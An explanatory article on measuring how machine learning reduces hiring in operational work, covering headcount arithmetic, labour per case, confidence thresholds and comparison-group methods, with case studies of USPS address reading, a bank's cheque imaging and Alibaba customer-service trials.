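# Using machine learning to reduce hiring in operational work, and how its effect on employment is measured

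## What it means for machine learning to reduce hiring

Machine learning is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Companies use it in operational work, meaning recurring work on similar cases, such as calls, claims, invoices, shipments or documents. A predictive model gives each case a score or a label, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. An agent carries out a series of steps in other software, such as opening a claim, checking the policy and issuing the payment. When one of these systems does part of the work, a company may be able to process more cases without hiring as many people. This effect is hard to establish because there is no record of how many people the company would otherwise have hired.

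JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, is a typical case. In 2025 it added a net 1.7 million checking accounts, and accounts per operations employee in its consumer division rose by 6%. Across the bank, client-facing staff grew while operations and support staff shrank. These figures come from the bank's *2026 Company Update* (2026), the transcript of a February presentation to investors by its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum. He also said that the bank had doubled its number of AI uses in production, with customer service among the main targets. The spread of AI coincided with the fall in operations staff, but that doesn't show that AI caused it.

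Barnum gave another explanation for the staffing pattern, which was that management had set out a year earlier to discourage hiring as the default response to any problem. Older technology also contributed. Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase’s IT, AI bets* reports that at the bank's 2025 investor day, Marianne Lake, the head of the consumer division, put the rise in accounts per operations employee at 25% over five years. She said AI had contributed, but a lot of the gain was "good old-fashioned process automation". Asianet Newsable reports that Lake later said the yearly improvement had gone from about 3% to about 6%. If the first 3% would have continued anyway, only about half of the latest gain needs a new explanation, and that half could come from the hiring rule as well as from AI.

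Measuring the model's effect on employment requires a counterfactual, which here is the number of operations staff the bank would have employed without the model but with the same accounts, hiring rule and older automation. Nobody can observe that number, so it has to be estimated.

### Hires, departures and layoffs

Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. Analysts often convert it to full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two half-time employees count as one. A change in one division's headcount may not match the change across the company. *JPMorgan Chase Says AI Could Cut Headcount By 10% in Some Divisions* (Shibu, 2025) reports Lake's forecast of a 10% reduction in operations and account services, at a bank whose total staff had grown by more than 20% in five years.

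Separations are all departures from a company, including resignations, retirements and dismissals. Attrition covers only the departures that the employer did not initiate, and companies usually give it as a yearly share of headcount. Over any period,

**change in headcount = hires − separations**

This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the cause of the change. For example, a hypothetical insurer has 125 claims handlers, and 20 of them resign or retire each year (16% attrition). If the insurer hires 20 people, the team stays at 125. If it hires five, the team ends the year at 110. The layoff count is zero in both cases. Transfers affect a single team's headcount in the same way. A handler who moves to the sales department reduces the team's headcount but not the company's.

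Employers in customer service report hiring freezes and transfers more often than dismissals. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) presents a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 45% reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving agents into other business units and 20% used forced reductions. Layoff counts would include only the forced reductions. The percentages don't show how many of the freezes AI caused, since companies also stop hiring when sales are weak.

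### From tasks to headcount

A workflow is the fixed sequence of steps by which a company receives, handles, checks and closes a case. A model usually takes over some of the steps and leaves the rest. *AI and jobs*, a review of the economic literature (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), explains this with the task framework. For each task, the company compares the cost of using a worker with the cost of using a machine and picks the cheaper option. Workers and machines can substitute for each other within a task, but one task cannot replace another. Even if software reads a claim form in seconds, someone or something still has to decide the claim before the insurer can pay it. If the model does three of five steps, people still have to do the other two, and perhaps a new one, checking the model's output.

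A tool can also speed up a worker on a task that stays with the worker. Either way the saving shows up in labour per case: all human time spent on the workflow, including checking and repair, divided by the number of cases closed. The number of people the company needs is then

**headcount = cases × labour per case ÷ hours per worker**

Suppose the insurer's 125 handlers close 300,000 claims a year at 40 minutes each. That is 200,000 hours of work, or 1,600 hours per handler. A model that reads the documents cuts the handling time to 30 minutes per claim. With the same 300,000 claims, the insurer now needs 94 handlers, and it can reach that number in under two years by not replacing people who leave. With 400,000 claims, it still needs 125 handlers, but without the model it would have needed 167.

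Hires avoided are the hires a company would have made without the model, minus the hires it made. If the growth to 400,000 claims happens within one year, and 20 handlers leave in that year, the insurer hires 20 people with the model and would have hired 62 without it. That is 42 hires avoided behind a flat headcount. (The calculation assumes that the extra claims would have arrived anyway. If cheaper handling let the insurer cut its prices and win those customers, the true number is smaller.)

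Company figures seldom fit these terms exactly. *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026* (Ohlemeier, 2026) carries a release in which the freight broker C.H. Robinson reports that productivity has risen more than 60% in both main divisions since the end of 2022. If that means shipments per employee at unchanged hours, labour per shipment fell by at least 37.5%, and the broker would need at least 60% more shipments to keep the same headcount. The freight market shrank throughout the period, so the broker probably needed fewer people even while it gained market share. The company credits both AI and Lean, a management method for removing wasted steps from a process, so the gain due to AI alone is unknown.

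It is hard to decide what to count as a case at Lemonade, an insurer that sells online. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports that the company had added 1.2 million customers since the third quarter of 2022, while headcount fell by 6%. Lemonade ended 2025 with 2.98 million customers, so customers per employee rose by nearly 80% over that period. Carrier Management (2026) reports that a few months later Lemonade highlighted a different ratio, about $1 million of premium per employee. Premium is a poor substitute for cases because it also rises with price. In 2025 it grew by 31%, while the number of customers grew by 23%. The cost of handling a pet insurance claim, which fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, is closer to labour per case, but it also changes with wages and the mix of claims.

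Capacity and workload are also easy to confuse. Ermacora (2026), in *Measure AI by the Work Your Team Can Handle*, writes that his finance staffing firm nearly doubled in size in a year without adding anyone to its matching team. Each matcher can now handle five to eight client searches at once instead of one or two. If the number of searches grew in line with the firm, labour per search fell by about half, unless the matchers had spare time before. The larger increase, from one or two searches at once to five or more, is in capacity, some of which may still be unused.

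A team can stay the same size without using machine learning. Dunham (2026), in *An animal hospital's workforce nearly tripled. Can AI help HR keep up?*, describes a hospital that grew to more than 700 employees while its human resources team did not grow. The article presents AI as a possible way to keep up, which suggests that something else has kept the team from growing so far. Perhaps the HR staff work longer hours or spend less time on each employee.

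### Saved labour, fewer hires and fewer jobs

Someone who says that AI "replaced 42 claims handlers" may mean that the model saved labour, that the insurer hired fewer people, or that fewer people in the economy have jobs. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

To show that a model saved labour, the insurer needs records of human time per case, with and without the model, on claims of similar difficulty. The records have to include the time people spend on cases the model could not finish. JPMorganChase's payments business has a roughly similar figure. According to Constellation Research, its transaction volumes rose by more than 50% in a few years while AI models cut manual exceptions, the transactions that a person has to sort out, by more than 50%. This is decent evidence of less manual work per transaction, provided the remaining exceptions did not become much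 harder, but it doesn't show whether the bank hired fewer people as a result. A company can use the saved hours to shorten queues, reduce overtime or do work it used to leave undone, without changing its hiring plan.

Testing the claim about hiring therefore requires data on the company's own hires and separations, and an estimate of the hires it would have made without the model. Even perfect records from one company are not enough to measure the effect on total employment. The 42 people whom the insurer did not hire may be working for a competitor. The extra 100,000 claims may have come from a rival that then cut its own staff, in which case jobs were lost there while the insurer's headcount stayed flat. Measuring the total effect requires data on other employers and on workers, and has to account for lower prices raising demand.

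Researchers get different answers about AI's effects depending on whether they look at individual workers, firms or the whole economy. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds mixed but generally positive effects on individual workers' productivity, and an effect on total employment that is probably small for now. At the firm level, it cites human resources executives who see AI's impact more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

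### Estimating what would have happened

Some executives simply assert the counterfactual. In *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, Kobie (2026) interviews Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow. He said that business as usual would have added 9,500 people that year, including 3,500 through two acquisitions, but that AI had kept headcount flat without layoffs. Kobie notes that he did not explain the other 6,000 and that the company had grown by fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025. Since McDermott said revenue grew at the same rate as the year before, the previous year's headcount growth seems a reasonable first guess at the counterfactual, and it cuts the 6,000 by more than half. The headcount identity also implies that if 3,500 acquired employees joined and the total did not change, departures exceeded ordinary hires by about 3,500.

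Last year's growth is still a weak baseline, because demand, interest rates and management policy all change from year to year. Difference-in-differences addresses this by comparing the change over time in a group that received the model (the treated group) with the change in a group that did not (the comparison group). Suppose the insurer installs the model in its northern office and leaves its southern office without it for a year.

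| Office | Hires in the year before | Hires in the year after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North (with the model) | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| South (without it) | 38 | 30 | −8 |

Hiring fell by 18 where the model was used. It also fell by eight in the south, where there was no model, perhaps because fewer customers made claims. The estimated effect of the model is the difference between the two changes: −18 − (−8) = −10, or ten hires avoided. A simple before-and-after comparison would give an estimate of 18 hires avoided.

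The estimate assumes that without the model, hiring in the north would also have fallen by eight. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It fails if the insurer chose the northern office because business there was already declining. It also fails if the insurer sends northern claims to the southern office during the trial, since southern hiring is then no longer what it would have been without the model. The assumption would be more believable if hiring in the two offices had risen and fallen together for several years before the trial, though this would not prove it.

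Researchers often lack records of which employers use AI, so they compare occupations by AI exposure. This is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of that work people already use AI for. Researchers typically build the score by breaking an occupation into tasks, judging whether AI could do each task, and combining the judgements into a single number. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that most of these scores measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that decide whether an employer adopts it. A claims handler at an insurer that uses no AI gets the same score as one whose employer has automated half the workflow.

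According to SIEPR's brief, the US unemployment rate rose from 2022 to 2026 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The difference-in-differences is −0.08 points, so the most exposed workers did slightly better. This is evidence against large AI-driven job losses across exposed occupations, unless some other shock hit the least exposed workers harder over the same years. It is much weaker evidence about hiring, because someone who would have become a claims handler but found no opening and took a warehouse job instead is counted as employed in a low-exposure occupation.

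## Putting a model into a workflow and counting the labour left

Any estimate of hires avoided depends on how much human time a workflow still takes once a model is in place. Companies usually start by choosing a workflow, recording how it runs without the model, and running the model alongside staff for a while. Then they decide which cases the model can close alone, send the rest to people, audit a sample of the automated cases and fix the errors. Their most important decision is how many errors to accept in return for a higher automation rate, the share of cases closed without a person handling them.

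### Before the model closes any cases

A workflow suits a model when it has many similar cases and someone can check the outcomes. More cases spread the cost of installing the model, and checking outcomes lets the company find out how often the model is wrong. Banks, for example, read the amounts on many deposited cheques and can check that they add up to the total on the customer's deposit slip. Customer service is harder to check. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers rated only 17% of the chats, so the researchers also counted how many customers came back within seven days with the same problem.

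A company can also give the model only the easy part of a workflow. Alibaba let its agent handle standardised requests, which made up less than 10% of chats. This limits both the harm from errors and the labour saved, since people still handle more than 90% of chats.

Before introducing the model, the company needs a baseline of the time staff spend per case, their error rate, and the mix of easy and hard cases. Software logs are more precise than managers' estimates but miss time spent on the phone. A few weeks of records are easier to collect, but a full year also covers the seasonal peaks. The baseline needs the staff's error rate because only errors above that rate should be attributed to the model.

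In a parallel run, the model produces an answer for every case while staff continue to close all of them, and the company compares the two sets of answers. This saves no labour, but the model's errors do no harm. A cheaper option is to test the model on a fixed set of past cases. Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju proposed such a set for the address-reading software at the US Postal Service (USPS) in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*. It would contain one million handwritten addresses from at least 120 of the 251 sites that used the software. People would have to establish the correct answers, which is so expensive that the plan covered only 100,000 of the addresses. Two people could read the same image, with a third to settle disagreements. A fixed test set also goes out of date, since ZIP codes change and last year's correct answer may now be wrong.

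### Setting the confidence threshold

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. The confidence threshold is the score a case must reach before the company lets the model close it. Staff handle the cases below the threshold, which are called exceptions. Lowering the threshold raises the automation rate but lets more wrong answers through, while raising it means staff redo many cases that the model had right.

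The best setting depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with an exception. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes this trade-off at a large US bank, given the pseudonym Cabot Bank, that used software to read the amounts on cheques. When the software rejected a cheque, someone had to type in the amount. When it misread one, an employee or a customer had to notice the mistake later, and correcting it took much more work. The bank therefore tuned the software to minimise the total cost of processing rather than to read as many cheques as possible.

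If staff time were the only cost, the company should let the model close a case whenever

**chance of an error × repair time + average audit time < time to handle the case by hand**

Suppose a case takes 8 minutes by hand and an error takes 20 minutes to repair. Auditing one automated case in ten, at 3 minutes each, adds an average of 0.3 minutes per automated case. Automation then saves time as long as the chance of an error is below (8 − 0.3) ÷ 20, or 38.5%. Few companies would accept that many errors, because a wrong payment costs money and annoys customers. If the full cost of an error equals 200 minutes of staff time, the limit falls to about 3.9%. A company that ignores these other costs can make its labour saving look better by lowering the confidence threshold for automating a case.

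The scores also have to be accurate. If the model is right in only 80% of the cases it scores at 95%, the company will let through far more errors than it intended. The parallel run is a good time to check this.

A supplier whose pay depends only on the automation rate has the same incentive to lower the threshold. USPS's 1999 contract to upgrade its address readers dealt with this by rewarding the supplier both for reading more than 75% of handwritten mail and for reducing errors (Mayer, 1999, *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*).

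### Exceptions, audits and repairs

The company can send exceptions to anyone who is free, which makes scheduling easy, or sort them by difficulty, as Cabot Bank did. A fast typist there saw only the box with the amount in figures. If the figures were illegible, the typist passed the image to a slower colleague, who looked at the whole cheque and compared the figures with the amount in words. This kept difficult cheques from holding up the fast typists.

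Staff can also start from the model's unfinished work. USPS's *2000 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001) explains that operators who received the computer's partial reading of an address could often complete it with very few keystrokes. The risk is that people accept a suggested answer without checking it.

In a live conversation, a worker may have to step in before the model has finished. Alibaba assigned each of the agent's chats to a worker, who could take over at any time, and an algorithm flagged chats that seemed likely to fail. The time workers spend watching the agent is labour, even if they never take over.

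The company can audit automated cases at random or concentrate on those that look risky. Checking risky cases finds more errors per hour, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. If the true rate is 2%, a random audit of 700 cases will still find only about 14 errors. The estimated rate will have a margin of about one percentage point either way, so the audit cannot reliably distinguish 2% from 2.5%.

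Repairing an error may involve finding the case, reversing a payment and writing to the customer. The company can also deal with the cause, for example by sending all invoices with a certain layout to a person until the model reads them correctly. This lowers the automation rate for a while but prevents the error from recurring.

### Adding up the remaining labour

With the model in place, labour per case has three parts:

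**labour per case = (exception time + audit time + repair time) ÷ cases closed**

where each time is the total for the whole workflow. Staff who supervise the model continuously add a fourth item.

A hypothetical office processes 10,000 invoices a month, which take an average of 6 minutes each by hand. The model closes 70% of them. The other 30% are harder and take staff 8 minutes each. Staff also audit 10% of the automated cases at 3 minutes each, and 2% of the automated cases cause extra errors that take 20 minutes each to repair.

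| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---:|
| Everything by hand | 10,000 × 6 minutes | 1,000 |
| Exceptions | 3,000 × 8 minutes | 400 |
| Audits | 700 × 3 minutes | 35 |
| Repairs | 140 × 20 minutes | 47 |
| Total with the model | | 482 |

Labour per invoice falls from 6 minutes to 2.9, so automating 70% of invoices saves about 52% of the labour. More than half of the gap between those percentages arises because the model closes the easier cases. If the exceptions always took 8 minutes by hand, the other invoices must have averaged just over 5 minutes, so they made up 70% of the invoices but only 600 of the 1,000 hours. The rest of the gap comes from audits and repairs, which take 82 of those 600 hours.

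The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Hours left | Labour saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 482 | 52% |
| Staff audit 20% of automated cases | 517 | 48% |
| 4% of automated cases cause errors | 528 | 47% |
| Exceptions take 10 minutes | 582 | 42% |
| The model closes 60% of cases | 603 | 40% |

After the automation rate, the time per exception matters most, because exceptions account for 83% of the remaining hours. Two more minutes per exception would add more than twice as much labour as doubling the error rate. If each exception took a little over 18 minutes, there would be no saving. A company's claim of 70% automation is therefore hard to judge without knowing how long the other 30% take.

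### Handwritten addresses at the US Postal Service

USPS has used software to read addresses for decades, so its records show what happens to the staff who handle exceptions as the software improves. Its sorting machines follow barcodes. When the computer can't read an address, it sends an image to a remote encoding centre, where an operator called a keyer types in the missing information. The sorting plant then prints the barcode on the envelope.

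At first this system created jobs. *Remote Barcoding Costs*, a report by the congressional audit office (GAO), says that USPS decided in July 1991 to contract out the keying, which it expected to save $4.3 billion over 15 years, but reversed the decision in November 1993 after an arbitration award. Temporary staff at the centres then became the largest source of growth in the service's non-career workforce, according to GAO's *Postal Employment and Barcoding* (1995). The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994. USPS expected it to operate for ten years, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016).

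*Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* (Saldarini, 1999) reports that handwriting recognition went into service just before Christmas 1997. Computers sorted 2% of handwritten mail that year and about 53% by July 1999.

| Year | Addresses read by computer | Centres open | People at the centres | Images per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1997 | 2% of handwritten | 55 | about 32,000 at the peak | 52 million |
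| End of 2000 | 72% of handwritten | 32 | – | – |
| 2005 | over 80% of handwritten | 15 | – | – |
| 2015 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages | 1 | over 1,600 | 5.5 million |
| 2022 | – | 1 | about 870 | 3 million |
| 2024 | about 99% | 1 | over 730 | 2.3 million |

The peak and the 2022 figures come from The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. The 2015 figures and the 1997 total of 19 billion images come from the Tribune. USPS reported the fall to 15 centres in its annual statement for 2005. The trade magazine Mailing Systems Technology reports that the read rate for handwriting had passed its 80% target for 2004. The latest figures are from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

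Staffing depends on how many addresses the computer fails to read. During one upgrade, the read rate for handwriting rose from 57% to 72%, so the unread share fell from 43% to 28%. At a constant volume of mail, keyers would have about a third fewer handwritten images to process. USPS closed 23 of the 55 centres between September 1999 and early 2001.

A rounded read rate near 100% is almost useless for predicting staffing. USPS's *Employees who decipher illegible addresses spotlighted* (2015) put the share of letters that machines could sort at 99%. USPS gave about the same read rate in 2024, but the number of employees had fallen by about 54% since 2015. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would be enough to halve the number of exceptions. The number of images is a much better guide to staffing, and it fell by 58% over the same period.

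Comparing read rates can also mislead when they cover different kinds of mail. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009) says that computers could once read 2% of handwritten addresses and could now process 95% of the mail. The 95% figure appears to include printed addresses, which are easier to read, so comparing it with the 2% figure overstates the improvement in reading handwriting.

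USPS could not make all of these cuts by leaving vacancies open. In 1999 a vice president, John Rapp, told Mayer that the service could no longer rely on attrition as the work at the centres shrank. When USPS announced in 2009 that it would close its centre in Glendale, Arizona, it promised the 227 career employees other postal jobs. The 500 part-time temporary employees got help finding work elsewhere. USPS could therefore end most of the jobs at Glendale without reassigning anyone. Because so many of the staff were part-time, headcount is also only a rough measure of hours worked.

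USPS attributes the decline to both better software and a big drop in the number of handwritten letters. New work at the remaining centres, including parcels, redirected mail and customs declarations, offset some of the decline. The images probably also became harder. Barbara Batin, the manager in Salt Lake City, told The Postal Record that the machines handled the easier mail and left keyers with images that took a little longer.

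Hard cases were also expensive elsewhere in the postal system. In 2000, staff sorted about 8% of letters by hand, but those letters accounted for half the labour cost of processing letters. That share is consistent with USPS's figure that machine sorting cost a tenth as much as manual sorting.

### Cheques on two floors of a bank

In 1994, Cabot Bank introduced cameras that took digital images of its cheques and character-recognition software that read the amounts. Autor and colleagues interviewed staff and managers in two departments and obtained the bank's productivity records from before and after the change.

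The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before 1994 a single proof machine operator removed the staples from a batch of cheques, typed in the amounts, added them up and tracked down discrepancies. By 1999 the software read about 57% of the amounts. But the number of workers per million cheques a night fell by only 21%, from 67 in 1988 to 53 in 1998, because people still did the rest of the job. Of the 53, 16 prepared the paper, 22 balanced the deposits and 15 typed in the amounts that the software couldn't read.

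The department nevertheless grew from 67 people to 148, because the volume rose from 1 million cheques a night to 2.8 million. At the old rate, it would have needed about 188 people. The bank made the change without layoffs, but most of the new business came from acquisitions, so people at the acquired banks had presumably processed many of those cheques before.

Upstairs, clerks handled the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention because of an overdraft, a stop-payment order or an amount large enough to require a signature check. The bank called these exceptions, although the problem was with the cheque or the account, not the software. In 1994, 650 people processed 65,000 exceptions a day. Each clerk handled one type of problem, so three clerks might each have to find the same cheque in a large box of paper, and the customer might be charged two fees by mistake.

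Before the imaging system was ready, managers asked the clerks how to improve the work, and then gave each clerk all the problems on a set of accounts. The same workload took 530 people by the end of 1995 and 470 by the end of 1996, when imaging was in place. Staff turnover of 30% a year let the bank eliminate the 180 positions without layoffs.

Anyone who simply compared staffing before and after would attribute the loss of all 180 positions to the technology, although 120 of them had gone before the clerks could use it. The technology may still have contributed to the reorganisation, which Autor and colleagues suggest managers may have found worthwhile only because they knew imaging was coming. The records can show when each reduction happened, but not how many of the 120 positions the bank would have cut if it had never planned to buy the system.

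The same technology led to narrower jobs downstairs and broader ones upstairs. Images made it easy to pass a cheque from one worker to the next, so downstairs the bank followed its supplier's advice and split the proof machine operator's job into specialised ones. Upstairs, the problems on one account were often connected, so a clerk who saw all of them could avoid mistakes. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that preparing cheques paid about 5% less than proof machine operators had earned. Upstairs, the average wage rose from $10.64 an hour to $13.50 after adjusting for inflation, and managers began to recruit college graduates. A Cabot manager told the researchers that some other banks had installed cheque imaging but kept a separate job for each type of problem, so these changes were not inevitable.

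## Measuring the labour saved against a comparison group

Cabot Bank had no comparison group, such as a similar department without cheque imaging. A company needs one to measure how much labour a model saves. It also has to decide beforehand what counts as a finished case and how well staff have to do the work.

### Choosing the unit of output

The unit should be what the workflow exists to produce, which for the hypothetical insurer is a correctly settled claim rather than a document read or a message sent. A model can speed up an early step while cases pile up at a later one. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports this problem in software development, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. AI coding tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the gain did not fully carry over into finished software. After firms adopted AI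 agents, reviews of new code took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Measuring only the writing of code would therefore have overstated the gain.

The company also has to hold both groups to the same quality standard, since staff can save time by doing the work badly. The insurer could count a claim as closed only if nobody reopens it within 30 days, and apply this rule to claims handled with and without the model. A longer period would catch more mistakes but delay the result. If quality still differs between the groups, the insurer should report the difference next to the time saved, because the extra work on many more reopened claims may cancel out a 10% saving.

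Time per case is harder to define when people work on several cases at once. A worker who handles three chats over the same nine minutes spends about three minutes on each, although each chat lasts nine. Chats can get shorter without saving labour, for example because the worker switches between customers less often. Dividing the hours worked by the number of chats closed gives a better estimate of labour per case.

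### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Comparing the time per case before and after a model is introduced attributes the whole change to the model, including any part caused by a different mix of cases. Suppose half of the insurer's claims are simple and take 20 minutes, and the other half are complex and take 60. The average is 40 minutes. If simple claims rise to 60% the next year, the average falls to 36 minutes, which looks like a 10% saving even if the insurer hasn't introduced a model. The season and the experience of the staff can also change the average.

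Alibaba avoided this problem when it tested an assistant that suggested replies to its customer service workers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared workers who had the assistant with workers who did not. It also reported simple before-and-after averages for the workers who had it, so readers can see how far the two methods differ.

| Measure | Before | After | Before-and-after change | Estimate with a comparison group |
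|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat duration | 534 seconds | 508 seconds | −5.0% | −1.1% |
| Time to identify the problem | 41.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds | −6.2% | −7.9% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.27 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

The before-and-after comparison overstates the reduction in chat duration more than fourfold, but it understates the time saved in identifying the problem. Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers averaged the data. The rest reflects changes that also affected workers without the assistant. The workers had been in the job for an average of about four months, so they were probably still getting faster. The trial period also included the Lunar New Year, which may have changed what customers asked about.

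### Forming the comparison group

Assigning workers or cases at random is the most reliable way to form the groups. If the insurer randomises claims, every handler does some with the model and some without, so differences in skill between handlers cancel out. But handlers may apply what they learn from the model to the other claims, which hides part of its effect. Randomising handlers instead reduces this problem and shows how the model affects the rest of their work. It requires more handlers, because a few unusually fast ones could distort the result in a small group.

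A company that doesn't want to withhold the model from any team can introduce it team by team, in a staggered rollout. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group for difference-in-differences. Choosing the order at random keeps managers from starting with the teams that are already improving fastest, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

Some workers who receive a tool don't use it, so the effect of access is smaller than the effect of use. Researchers can estimate the effect of use as

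**effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in the share of cases where workers use the tool**

At Alibaba, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised the share of chats in which workers used it by about 25 percentage points. Using it therefore shortened chats by about 4%. This calculation assumes that the assistant has no effect on workers who ignore it, and Ni and colleagues found no significant effect on those who never used it. The 1.1% figure is the relevant one for planning staff numbers, because the company also employs the people who ignore the assistant.

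Detecting a small effect takes a very large sample. Chat durations at Alibaba varied so much that a 1.1% difference would be hard to tell from chance with fewer than about 60,000 chats in each group. For a 15% difference, about 330 would be enough. Both figures are minimums, because chats handled by the same worker tend to be alike. A company with a few thousand cases a month can detect a large saving, but a measured saving of 1% or 2% would be hard to tell from chance.

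### An early assistant at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the staggered rollout of a chat assistant to 5,172 customer support workers at a large business software company and its subcontractors. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more customer issues per hour, so labour per issue fell by about 13% (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). Resolved issues per hour is a good measure for this work because it accounts for workers handling several chats at once and excludes chats that ended without a solution. The gain came from shorter chats, more chats per hour and a slightly higher share of issues resolved.

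Most of the benefit went to less skilled and less experienced workers, who resolved 30% more issues per hour. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled and experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that during unexpected outages of the assistant, workers were still more productive than before they received it, which suggests that they had learned from it.

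The assistant used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, so the 15% is a starting point. Current models are far more capable and can close some cases without a person, but scaling up this result wouldn't show how much labour they save. The study is also better evidence about labour per issue than about hiring. Fewer workers left after the company introduced the assistant, especially newer ones, which would reduce the need for replacements even if nobody worked faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the company's overall demand for labour.

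### A later assistant at Alibaba

Alibaba's trial ran for four weeks in January and February 2024. It covered 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job, and 2,895 of them, chosen at random, received the assistant. When a chat began, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers used the suggestions in about 22% of chats.

The assistant had a small effect on chat duration largely because it mainly helped workers identify the problem, which took about 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat. Cutting that time to zero would have shortened chats by less than 8% unless later steps had also sped up. Customers were slightly happier, but they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not give workers any new powers to solve problems, such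 as approving refunds that the rules did not allow.

Workers with the assistant also did not handle significantly more chats per day than those without it in any of the five groups into which Ni and colleagues divided them by their customer ratings before the trial. The platform's matching algorithm decided who received each chat, so workers may not have been able to take on more chats when they finished sooner.

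The results differed between the highest-rated and lowest-rated workers. In the lowest-rated fifth, the assistant shortened chats by 5.7% and raised ratings by 0.81 points. In the highest-rated fifth, chat duration did not change significantly, but ratings fell by 0.28 points and the share of customers who came back rose by 0.9 percentage points. When these workers used the suggestions, they took about 9% longer to respond. They also seem to have spent more time on other chats, though the evidence for this is weaker. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a way of working that had suited them.

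Some of this difference may be regression to the mean. Workers can land in the lowest-rated fifth because they happened to get several angry customers, and their ratings would then tend to recover without any help. Among workers in that group who had the assistant, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98. Ni and colleagues attribute almost exactly this gain to the assistant, so their estimate allows for little natural recovery. They adjust for day-to-day changes common to all workers, but that would not remove a recovery limited to one group. Regression to the mean could also exaggerate the harm to the best workers, though some harm is plausible because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small decline in quality among the most skilled.

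### An AI agent with workers on standby

By August 2024 Alibaba was testing the AI agent described in the previous section, which talked to customers itself while a worker stood by to take over. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers, 302 of whom Alibaba had randomly assigned to work with the agent. The data cover two weeks before Alibaba introduced the agent and 17 days with it.

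Chats became about 3% shorter overall. On the standardised requests that the agent could handle, they became about 15% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. The rate at which customers came back did not change significantly.

Of the chats that the agent started, only 35% ended without a worker taking over. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker had handled from the start. The table converts their logarithmic estimates into ordinary percentages.

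| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in duration | Change in rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 |
| A worker took over after a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change |
| A worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| A worker took over after the customer became frustrated | 9% | +50% | −0.93 |

Exceptions therefore took longer than if a person had handled them from the start, which used up much of the time saved on other chats. The exact figures are uncertain because matching cannot identify which of the chats handled by people would have gone wrong with the agent. The chats that frustrated customers may have been harder from the beginning, and those the agent finished alone may have been easier.

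The agent also shortened the chats it did not handle by 1.8% and raised their ratings by 0.09 points. Those chats made up 94% of the total, so this small change in length accounted for more than half of the overall reduction in chat duration. An evaluation limited to the agent's own chats would have excluded this effect.

Wang and colleagues think that the agent freed workers to concentrate on the remaining customers. Workers switched away from those customers' chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to someone else. The chats became only about eight seconds shorter, so most of the reduction may be time workers used to spend on other customers, rather than labour saved on the chat itself. The pay rules may also have contributed. Workers had a financial reason to give their own chats more attention, because ratings and other measures of quality affected their pay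 for those chats, whereas pay for the agent's type of chat depended on volume.

These three studies measured time and quality but not staffing. Alibaba's trials lasted only a few weeks, and the company gave the tool to all its workers as soon as each trial ended, which left no comparison group for studying later hiring. In the 2024 agent trial, Alibaba paid workers for chats that the agent finished alone, so the time saved did not directly reduce the wage bill.

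### Comparing service metrics

Many companies judge a model by the routine figures from their customer service software instead of running a trial. One popular figure is the share of contacts that never reach staff, called deflection or containment. It is easy to count, but it includes customers who give up in frustration as successes. The share of contacts resolved is a better measure in principle, but its reliability depends heavily on who decides that a problem is resolved. If the chatbot marks its own chats as resolved whenever the customer stops typing, the two figures may be almost the same.

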